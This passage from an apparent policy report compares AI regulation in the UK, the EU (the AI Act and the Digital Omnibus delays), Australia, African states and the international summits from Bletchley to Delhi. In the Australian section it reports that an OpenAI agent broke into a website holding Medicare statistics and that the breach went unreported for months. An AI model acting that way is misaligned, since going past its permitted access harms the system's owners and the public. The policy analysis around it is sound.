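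The government's language was now almost back to Sunak's at the start. Burnham spoke of a "tipping point" and of acting "urgently", but now to control AI. His government still wanted adoption too. The new committee is supposed to unlock AI's opportunities as well as manage its dangers, and in September he had announced a partnership with the Pentagon to deliver military AI faster. Still, if talk of a race had been the main obstacle to the manifesto's law, the autumn of 2026 was a favourable time to revive it. The government had said in October that it was "examining stronger legal protections", and Burnham acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Smout and Piper's *UK PM Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI*. A few weeks is too short a time to judge. But if 2027 passes without a bill, lobbying, relations with Washington and the difficulty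 of legislating will look like better explanations than the adoption drive.

Burnham did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would make operators of essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would fine those that don't comply. It places no duties on the developers of frontier models. It also did not cover government services like the one that attackers had just disrupted. For those services, ministers offered an amendment committing themselves to a review.

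## The European Union: a competitiveness drive and delayed duties for high-risk AI

The European Union (EU) already had a binding law on advanced AI when Labour promised one for Britain. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages over three years. In July 2026, after two years of official warnings that Europe was falling behind, the EU amended the Act to postpone its main duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months. But the amendment also gave the EU's AI Office more power, and a week later the Commission gained the right to fine developers of general-purpose models.

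### From "slow agony" to "AI first"

The European Commission had asked Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, for his personal view of Europe's economic future, according to the Commission's *The future of European competitiveness*. He published his report on 9 September 2024, less than six weeks after the AI Act entered into force. "This is an existential challenge," he wrote, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Draghi Report Says EU Faces ‘Existential’ Competitive Challenge for Tech Investment*. ANSA's *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024) summarised him as saying that Europe had to choose between changing course and a "slow agony", and that AI offered it a window to regain ground lost to the United States in the internet era. Draghi thus combined catch-up framing with window framing, though his subject was the whole economy, including energy prices and an ageing population.

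Opponents of the AI Act quickly took up the report. ITIF's *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) called for the EU to rescind the Act and start again. ITIF noted that the American company Scale AI had chosen London over the EU for a headquarters, and that Meta had withheld a new model from Europe because of regulatory concerns. None of the Act's duties had started by then, so only the companies' expectations of the Act could have deterred them.

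The European Commission used similar language but defended the AI Act. Its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), published in April, said that the global race was "far from over" and that swift action was "of highest priority". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the "time to act is now", according to Finance Connect's *European Commission unveils AI Continent Action Plan* (2025). The plan included large new computing centres and a drive to raise €200 billion of investment. Yet the Commission described the Act's safety rules as a selling point for European companies. It promised a help desk, faster work on technical standards and a consultation on where uncertainty about the rules was holding back adoption.

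By October the focus had moved from building AI to using it. In its *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), the European Commission described a "unique window of opportunity" and complained that only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI. It committed about €1 billion and asked companies and public bodies to follow an "AI first policy". The strategy's web page defines this policy more mildly than the name suggests, as considering AI as a possible solution whenever an organisation makes a strategic decision, and weighing the benefits and risks.

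The Commission encourages public bodies to buy European AI, preferably open source, so that their spending helps European start-ups. It is building a shared collection of reusable tools for them and paying for up to four pilot projects in which administrations use generative AI, for example to answer citizens' questions. It will also revise its guidance on how public bodies' computer systems work together to include "AI first". The strategy is not a law and sets no deadline or quota for public bodies. In a survey the Commission cites, 52% of public managers said their administration already used at least one AI tool.

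In its strategy, the Commission wrote that uncertainty and a lack of guidance were the biggest obstacles to applying the AI Act and were slowing the use of AI. It did not blame strict rules for slow adoption. This diagnosis supports writing the guidance faster, but it can also support postponing the rules until the guidance exists, which the Commission proposed six weeks later.

### What the AI Act covers

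The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. These are either systems for listed uses, including hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, or AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works, and make it accurate, secure and open to human oversight.

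General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules because one model can serve thousands of uses. Developers must document these models, and developers of the most capable ones must also test for and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems.

The Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed that August (CMS, 2026). The main duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect.

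### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, in a package that also covered data protection. The proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of standards and guidance. Once the Commission confirmed that these were ready, developers would have had six months to comply for the listed uses and a year for products. Even if the standards were unfinished, the duties would have started by December 2027 for the listed uses and by August 2028 for products.

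The European Parliament and the national governments, which both had to agree, turned those latest dates into fixed ones. They had to finish before 2 August 2026, when the first high-risk duties would otherwise have begun. Parliament voted on 16 June and the governments on 29 June. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* described its publication as coming "at the very last minute".

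| Duty or power | Original start | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| At least one national sandbox for supervised AI trials | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
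| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay will last much longer than 16 months for some systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole product line, so a company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones. The original Act also had this exemption, but the later start lets many more systems qualify.

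Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Suppose the hypothetical benefits office were in the EU and started using its tool for disability claims in November 2027. The Act lists AI that judges eligibility for benefits as high-risk, so under the original timetable the tool would probably have had to meet the requirements from its first day. Under the new timetable, the office could use the tool for nearly three years before it had to comply, if its design stayed much the same. Data protection law would still apply, and frequent updates might end the exemption early. But the Commission is urging public bodies to adopt AI during the years when new systems can qualify for the exemption.

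### What the EU cut and what it banned

The Omnibus also makes several duties permanently lighter:

- Organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- More small and medium-sized companies may use simplified documents and quality controls.
- AI that only helps users or improves performance does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
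- AI in machinery moves to the separate machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028.
- Developers who decide that a system on the high-risk list is not actually high-risk have less to enter in the public register.

The last change affects an exemption like the one US agencies applied to 110 uses that they were supposed to presume risky. A European developer can avoid the high-risk duties by judging that its system poses no significant risk. It must still register the system, document its assessment and show it to any authority that asks. But it no longer has to publish a short summary of its reasons, which would have let journalists and researchers spot weak ones. US agencies must still publish such a summary.

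EU legislators maintain that the simplifications do not reduce protection. This is plausible for the shorter forms for small companies, whose systems must still meet the same requirements. It is less plausible for staff training, where a weaker duty will probably mean less training. Another change could improve safety by allowing more organisations, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias.

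Legislators added the two new bans to the Commission's proposal. One covers AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudification" apps, and the other covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks the law if its system is meant to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The bans suggest that legislators were not intent only on removing burdens, but they address a harm that was already visible to the public, while the postponed duties are meant to find less visible faults before they hurt anyone.

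### The withdrawal of the liability directive

The EU also dropped the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI win compensation. Someone who sues over an AI system often cannot show how it caused the harm, because only the company can see how it works. The directive would have let courts order the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that the company's fault caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

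The Commission announced the withdrawal on 11 February 2025, the day JD Vance attacked excessive regulation in Paris. Officials must have prepared the decision before he spoke, though they already knew the US government's views. The Commission explained that it foresaw no agreement. National governments had not adopted a position in more than two years, which supports this explanation. Axel Voss, the German conservative leading Parliament's work on the directive, objected to the decision.

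The stalled negotiations suggest that the directive was not about to become law, so its withdrawal is weak evidence of displacement. A revised product liability law fills part of the gap. It applies to software and other products sold from December 2026 and covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but it would not help someone wrongly refused a job because of a biased tool.

### The AI Office gains power

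The Omnibus left the rules for general-purpose models almost unchanged. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself and order the developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

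Neither the US testing centre nor Britain's AISI has any of these powers. Anthropic could withhold a model from AISI without breaking the law, but a company that sells a model in Europe and refuses the Commission's request for information risks a fine.

The Omnibus also extended the office's supervision to more of the products built on these models. The office already supervised systems whose developer made the underlying model. It now also covers systems built on a model from another company in the same group, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in some areas, including regulated products and critical infrastructure.

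For these systems, the office can enter business premises, examine records and order changes. If a company obstructs an investigation, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, for example, could owe up to €5 million a day. The office must publish its decisions on violations and penalties and name the companies involved, which makes unwelcome findings harder to hide.

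The office's money and staff are less certain. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as people who could test a model. In the Omnibus, the European Union promises it "adequate resources" and a sufficient number of permanent experts, but gives no figures and leaves the money to the normal budget process. The office must handle incident reports, arrange checks of some high-risk systems before their release and answer national authorities' requests within four months. Without enough new staff, it could have less time for each case despite its greater legal powers.

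The office is also less independent than a separate regulator would be. It belongs to the Commission, which runs the adoption drive, and it can now set up a sandbox partly intended to get AI onto the market faster. An official who wanted to restrict a popular model would have to persuade the Commission, which has told Europe to put AI first.

### Were the standards really late?

The Commission's case for delay starts with the need for technical standards. A company selling a hiring tool must make it accurate and check it for bias, but the Act does not specify how accurate it must be or which tests to use. A European technical standard can supply these details, and a company that follows an officially approved one is presumed to comply. Without standards, a small company has to guess what the Act requires, and inspectors in 27 countries may disagree.

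Europe's standards bodies missed the Commission's deadline of the end of April 2025 for delivering the standards. That October, the Commission reported that a significant number of member states had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. Both problems existed before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so it did not invent them as a pretext for delay.

The Commission was responsible for some of the lateness, though. The Act required it to publish guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. These were still in draft when the Omnibus appeared that summer, according to Paul, Weiss. The Act also let the Commission write its own technical specifications if the standards were late. That would have taken time and expertise, but it was an alternative to postponing the duties.

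Part of the delay may have nothing to do with missing standards, the stated reason for it. The Commission's original proposal would have started the duties for listed uses six months after it confirmed that everything was ready. Under the final dates, companies will have until December 2027 to comply even if the standards are ready early that year. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, though, and they prevent the Commission from putting off its confirmation that everything is ready.

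### The case that Europe retreated

Critics saw the package as a concession to industry. In November 2025 more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions warned of a historic rollback of digital rights, objecting to the data protection changes as well as those to the AI Act. In January 2026 Europe's data protection authorities accepted the aim of simplification but opposed plans to end developers' duty to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk and organisations' duty to train their staff. Both duties survived in weaker forms.

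The sequence of events partly supports the critics. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties, but a Commission spokesman publicly ruled out any pause. In September Draghi said that Europe was in "an even more difficult situation" than a year before, as Agence Europe's *Mario Draghi reiterates his call for acceleration of investment and simplification* reports. In the same speech he called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood, and the Commission proposed one two months later.

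But in June, a month before the companies' letter, Virkkunen had said that parts of the Act might have to be delayed if the standards were not ready. The July refusal may only have been the official position before any decision. It is still awkward for the Commission, because the standards bodies had already missed their deadline by then. The Commission must therefore have learned something else before November or changed its mind for another reason.

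Washington's influence is harder to trace. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Commission had discussed changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration, but the content of the Omnibus suggests that American pressure was not decisive. The Omnibus kept the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, even though the leading developers of those models are mostly American. The delay for high-risk systems also helps European makers of medical devices and industrial equipment, which is more consistent with pressure from European industry. American companies gained something too, since many of them sell high-risk systems, and some may prefer one regulator in Brussels to 27 national ones.

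Late standards can explain the postponement, but competitiveness better explains the lighter training duty and the missing reasons in the register. In the Omnibus, the European Union refers to enhancing "competitiveness and innovation" and to higher-than-expected compliance costs. The delay probably had both causes. Some postponement was likely even without Draghi's warnings, but the drive to catch up made a long one easier to accept and led to changes that late standards did not require. The result is not a broad pause on regulation, as the National Law Review notes, but it does postpone the duties that would have protected people from faulty AI in hiring and policing.

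### Documents that could settle it

The most useful documents would be the forecasts that the standards bodies gave the Commission between April and November 2025. If the bodies pushed their expected completion date back sharply after July, the Commission had a good reason to change its position. If the date barely changed, pressure is a better explanation.

Drafts of the proposal would show when the delay first appeared and whether officials chose its length before or after they had a forecast. An internal paper comparing the delay with temporary specifications written by the Commission would also help, especially if it explained why officials rejected the specifications. Minutes of meetings with companies and American officials might show who asked for which clause, and when.

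Anyone living in the EU can ask for such papers under its access-to-documents law, though the Commission may withhold them to protect international relations or its own decision-making. It could cite international relations to withhold records of talks with Washington, but it would find it harder to use that reason for a timetable from the standards bodies.

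## Countries that say they must catch up: Australia and African states

In December 2025, Australia's government set aside duties comparable to those the EU had postponed, though the EU's were already law and Australia's Parliament had not yet voted on any of them. The government had announced a new testing institute one week earlier. Most African states have no AI strategy, and those that have one mainly present AI as a way to catch up with richer countries.

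### The guardrails of 2024

In September 2024 the Labor government proposed "mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and gave the public four weeks to comment. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, said in an announcement by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) that "Australians want stronger protections on AI." He also presented the rules as helpful to business. AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) quotes him saying that companies had asked for more clarity about using AI safely.

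The proposal defined high-risk AI and set out ten guardrails and three ways to put them into law. Developers of high-risk AI and organisations using it would have had to test it, keep records, let a person step in and give affected people a way to challenge the result, among other duties. According to *Mandatory Guardrails*, a summary by a group that responded to the consultation, officials also discussed catastrophic harm from AI weapons and the loss of control over advanced systems.

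Australian law already forbids age discrimination in hiring, whether a manager or a program sorts the applications. But if a company's program marked down older people, a rejected applicant would have to suspect the program, complain and find evidence, while the guardrails would have made the company test the program before using it. Existing laws do apply to AI, as ministers later argued, but outside a few fields such as medical devices, they mostly help after somebody has been harmed.

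### The advice to pause

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, recommended pausing work on the guardrails until the government had reviewed existing law for gaps, according to Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI*. Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort* reports that the commission estimated AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years, and that it said the government should pass AI-specific laws only as "a last resort".

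The A$116 billion is an estimate of what AI as a whole might add, not of what the guardrails would cost, and most uses of AI would not have counted as high-risk. Finding the gaps in the law before filling them is sensible, but The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* objected that people could suffer significant harm while officials were still looking.

The National AI Plan followed on 2 December. In its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), the government relied on existing, "largely technology-neutral" laws and left each regulator responsible for AI in its own field. It was considering narrower measures, such as limits on apps that make fake nude images, and promised it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more rules proved necessary. The chapter does not mention the guardrails or explain why ministers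 had abandoned them. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision "a major reversal". Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote that the government had given business what it wanted and partly met union demands about workers.

Ministers made the decision before all the reviews were finished. The Treasury had completed its review of consumer law, but the review of AI in healthcare was still under way. The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), reached the Treasurer on 10 December, eight days after the plan came out, so only the commission's interim advice can have influenced the decision.

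### Opportunity more than catching up

The safety chapter of the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) has no catch-up framing, and the ministers' foreword is about using AI to build "a fairer, stronger Australia". The Business Council of Australia, a lobby group for large companies, came closer to catch-up framing in *National AI Plan an important step forward*, which warned against "barriers that make Australia a slower or less attractive place to innovate".

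One of the clearest examples of catch-up framing came from a supporter of the guardrails. In July 2026 the Australian Academy of Science complained in *To make AI work for Australia’s interests* that the country's research spending "lags behind the OECD average" (the OECD is a group of mostly rich countries). In 2024 the Academy had urged swift action on the guardrails and on an economy-wide AI Act. A country can be behind in both research and safety rules, so catch-up framing can be used to argue for speeding up either.

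There is fairly good evidence that a law was on its way. The government had consulted on specific duties, and in August 2025 Information Age still described it as preparing to regulate AI. A productivity adviser recommended in writing that the government stop this work, citing AI's economic benefits. Because the advice came from someone whose job is productivity, it does not prove what ministers were thinking, but within four months they had done much of what it recommended.

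Labor governed throughout, so a change of party was not the cause. The change of minister from Husic to Tim Ayres may have mattered. Ministers may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington, since the plan mentions a forthcoming technology deal with the United States, but the timing is the only evidence for this. Hope of economic gain is the best-supported explanation. Because Australia had no guardrails in force, it missed a gain in safety but lost no existing protection.

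### An institute with no powers

The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. Officials called it "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach to AI" in a brief to ministers included in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). In another brief, they wrote that it "has no statutory powers" and is not an enforcement body. The Business Council liked this combination and said the institute could make adoption safe "without heavy-handed or duplicative regulation". Ministers were therefore offering the institute partly in place of rules.

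According to the briefs, its budget is A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that only A$3.5 million was for the first year, which leaves an average of just under A$9 million for each of the next three. The drop to A$7.9 million is therefore a small cut even before inflation. Dudley-Nicholson gives the annual budget of Britain's AISI as A$120 million, roughly 14 times that three-year average, and says Canada's institute has $50 million over five years.

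Officials planned four teams: one to watch for new risks, one to test models, one to advise agencies and one to work with regulators. The published parts of the briefs do not include staff numbers for these teams. The institute was supposed to start its own tests of frontier models by 30 April 2026. *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) noted that the institute was still recruiting in March, and it was recruiting again in June. By then the government had appointed Kate Conroy, who led the air force's work on AI, to a senior post there. It had also scrapped a planned advisory body of outside experts that was to help develop the guardrails.

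The institute's broad remit covers both dangerous abilities in models and harm that people suffer from AI in use, including unfair treatment, which Britain removed from AISI's work in 2025. The institute may publish research, but most of its findings are meant to reach companies and the public through the National AI Centre, which helps businesses adopt AI. The centre's staff have a reason to soften findings that would put customers off, though they also know how to explain such findings to small companies.

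Ayres told senators that the British and Canadian institutes also sit inside government departments, and that he expected "frank and fearless advice" from his own. A small institute can draw on the work of larger ones. In May 2026 Australia and Britain agreed that their institutes would share research and information about frontier models, and perhaps exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Australia's AI Safety Institute also has agreements with frontier AI companies and takes part in joint tests with other countries.

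### Binding rules return

The government changed course again in July 2026, seven months after setting the guardrails aside. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an Office of AI in his department and a set of Australian AI Standards, with legislation to follow in early 2027. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* described this as a move from voluntary to mandatory standards. Ministers also promised a framework for automated decisions by government agencies. Such decisions have been a sensitive issue since Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that raised welfare debts automatically.

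Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* quotes Albanese warning against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". A month earlier, the American restriction on Anthropic's models had cut off Australian researchers and companies. Albanese still wanted foreign investment, and the July package included faster approvals for data centres.

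The more detailed safety rules came after an AI agent from OpenAI broke into a website holding statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, but OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general address that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The breach therefore could not have prompted the July announcement, but it probably explains why the 10 November proposals put so much emphasis on prompt reporting of incidents.

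| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | National AI Plan, 2025 | Protections announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Whoever existing laws already cover | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Testing | Required | Institute tests, with no right to demand access | Companies must allow independent evaluation |
| Enforcement | Depended on the legal option chosen | Existing regulators | New regulator with "significant penalties" |
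| State of the law | Never introduced | No new general AI law | No draft bill yet |

Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties, including securing models throughout development, managing serious risks and publishing safety frameworks. The government has not said which companies or models will count as frontier AI. Albanese called Australia a "first mover", although the EU could already fine developers of general-purpose models.

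These duties would not replace everything Australia set aside. The employer with the biased hiring program is not a frontier AI company, so it would still have no general duty to test the program. Lander & Rogers similarly called the new approach more targeted than the 2024 guardrails. Ministers also still worry about investment. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) described them as trying to punish poor safety without driving companies away.

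The institute is currently an advisory branch of the industry department. If Parliament passes the November proposals, the institute will carry out the independent assessments, and a separate regulator will punish companies that refuse them. That would give the institute a legal means of getting access to frontier models, which AISI lacks. But the government set the institute's budget for advising, not for assessing every frontier company in the Australian market. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified testers would come from.

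### How African governments describe AI

African leaders use catch-up framing much more openly. Ethiopian prime minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan quote him at the start of *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, their July 2026 study of how African governments present AI.

They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements made from 2023 to 2026 by ten countries and the African Union, as well as the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union. They rated each document by hand because they had too few for statistical analysis of the text. They rated the strategies on tone (enthusiastic, cautious, or "instrumental", meaning that AI is a tool to manage), emphasis on development, prominence of safety, and how specific the plans for implementation and monitoring were. They sorted governments' speeches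 and statements by whether they mainly promoted growth, stressed governance or combined the two.

All 14 strategies got a high rating for development. The ratings for safety varied widely:

| Safety rating | Strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
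| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

These ratings are judgements of prominence and cannot be converted into a percentage of attention. Half of the strategies rate medium-high or better, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that African governments give safety comparatively little attention. Leaders' speeches fit that conclusion better. Of the nine countries in both columns, four rate lower in speeches than in strategies (Ethiopia drops from medium-high to low), and only South Africa rates higher.

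Iluobe and Selvan's stronger finding is that governments concentrate overwhelmingly on "proximate" risks from AI already in use, such as disinformation, bias and surveillance, rather than "structural" ones, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or the loss of human control. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal method for assessing risk, and Kenya's covers job losses and the power of technology platforms, but hardly any government discusses the loss of control over advanced systems at length.

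All this evidence concerns what governments say. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that strategies often promise more than a government can carry out, and that language barriers kept some material out of their collection.

### Is safety a luxury?

In economics, a luxury is something people spend a larger share of their income on as they grow richer. Iluobe and Selvan see some merit in treating AI safety as a luxury but argue that AI is already causing harm. Altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions around Kenya's 2022 election, and OpenAI reported attempts to use its technology to influence a presidential election in Ghana.

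That reply refutes the claim that the risks are too distant to matter, but not the claim that money does more good elsewhere. A minister who has to choose between hiring an AI inspector and a nurse could still reasonably choose the nurse, even with a full understanding of disinformation.

The ratings do not fit the luxury explanation very well either. Ethiopia and Rwanda are much poorer per person than Egypt, yet their strategies rate medium-high on safety and Egypt's rates low. However, writing a paragraph about safety costs almost nothing, so the ratings may be a poor guide to what a government would fund.

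Some safeguards are cheap in practice too. A government can prevent much misuse of surveillance by not buying the system, or by limiting who may search it. If it does neither, it may want the surveillance, and more money would not change that. Testing can also save money. Suppose a health ministry plans to spend $2 million on a diagnostic tool from abroad. A $100,000 trial on local patients would add 5% to the price and could prevent the ministry from wasting the $2 million. Iluobe and Selvan cite research finding that safety evaluations designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions, where languages and infrastructure differ.

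The argument that safety work is a luxury is strongest for the dangers of frontier models. Africa produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine learning and large language models, so a national testing institute would have few domestic developers to examine, and African countries would benefit from British tests without paying for them. Iluobe and Selvan answer that countries absent from the discussion will end up with rules that ignore their needs. Only one African country belongs to the international network of testing institutes. The risk of being left out is a good reason to join shared work, which costs far less than a separate institute in every country.

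They also suggest that large technology firms encourage governments to neglect safety by influencing which issues count as priorities. They base this on general research into the firms' power over policy, not on a case in which a company changed an African strategy.

### Why displacement is the wrong test for most African states

Most African states had no AI testing institute or AI law for urgency framing to displace. A government without money or specialists might have built neither, even if its leaders had never talked about skipping stages of development. Australia had at least taken its proposed guardrails to public consultation, so what happened next can be compared with that proposal.

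The African ratings also cannot isolate the effect of catch-up framing. Every strategy puts a high emphasis on development, so that emphasis cannot explain why Morocco rates high on safety and Senegal rates low. Tone varies more, and three of the four enthusiastic strategies rate low on safety, while neither of the two cautious ones does. But the same researchers judged both tone and safety from the same documents, and a cautious strategy will almost inevitably include more about risk.

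Iluobe and Selvan are more concerned that governments may find it difficult to add safeguards later, once ministries have signed contracts, built data systems and accepted foreign standards. This forecast is plausible, but nobody can yet measure how much capacity governments would lose.

Displacement could still occur in older oversight bodies. Several African states have data protection authorities and public auditors, and researchers could compare these bodies' budgets and caseloads before and after a state adopts an AI strategy.

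## The international summits from Bletchley to Delhi

Countries without their own testing institute can still help write international texts on AI safety. Since 2023, governments have written some of these texts at a series of summits. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Only the first title included the word "safety", though the titles did not commit governments to any policy.

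### Bletchley and Seoul

The UK government (2023) announced that the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed to the declaration at Bletchley. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" before turning to the dangers. The signatories gave developers of frontier models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans, and neither provision was enforceable. The summit's most concrete result was a scientific report on the risks of frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which ministers described in a statement to the UK Parliament.

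The agenda had already broadened by the Seoul summit. Leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China, signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the copy of the leaders' declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the leaders gave innovation and inclusivity equal rank with safety and supported practical uses of AI for development. President Biden was still in office, so Donald Trump's return to power cannot explain this first change.

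At Seoul, leading AI companies also promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks. Outsiders can check whether a company has published its plan, but not whether the company follows it. Governments agreed to link their testing institutes in a network. The UK government said members would share information about models' abilities, limits and risks, and monitor safety incidents.

### Paris and the two refusals

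At the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron declared "a time for innovation and acceleration", according to *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025), written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Vice President Vance was blunter. Whittlestone recalls him telling the audience that he was not there to talk about AI safety and that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

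In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) reports Vance's argument that restrictions would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. Vance wanted international rules that foster AI instead of strangling it, and he attacked two EU laws, on data protection and on online platforms, that can cost American companies large fines. Avoiding "ideological bias" was one of his four main points. Kraus explains that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. They could therefore despise the phrase without opposing tests of whether a model can help build a weapon, and the US testing centre kept running such tests under a new name.

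The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and Planet. Judging by Vance's speech, the best evidence available, the United States refused because it disliked international restraint. A British government spokesperson gave almost the opposite reason, saying that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. That explanation may have been a polite cover for staying close to Washington, but counting both refusals as evidence of a retreat from safety assumes that it was false.

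The signatures on five of the international texts since 2023 show how membership changed:

| Text | Who signed | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | No |
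| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies | No | No | No |

The Paris summit met only three weeks into Trump's second term, and France had been planning it since well before his election. Kraus traces France's change of position to late 2023. France had earlier proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. Eighteen months later, France, Germany and Italy argued for voluntary self-regulation of those models so that European companies could take part in "the global race of AI". In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral".

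France was therefore citing the AI race to argue against binding rules at about the time governments signed a warning about frontier AI at Bletchley. The order of events also suggests that a domestic company's interests mattered, and that the race gave France a respectable reason to protect them. The three governments did not succeed, and the final Act included duties for general-purpose models.

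Fuelle and Lang hoped Delhi would reconcile adoption with testing. Seven months before the summit, they urged governments to review their rules for AI agents, support shared tests and benchmarks, and discuss the security of models that anyone can download. Like Klaassen and McDonald, they think testing helps adoption, which gives an "impact" summit a reason to discuss safety. That reason is stronger for faults that customers notice, such as wrong answers, than for a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, which most buyers will never encounter.

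### How the G7's language changed

Kraus also compared statements by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. In 2023, through the Hiroshima process, its members produced principles and a code of conduct for AI developers that covered testing for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. Their 2024 documents discussed both risks and benefits, and even a paper on AI in tourism had several pages on possible harm. In June 2025 the leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that does not contain the word "safety".

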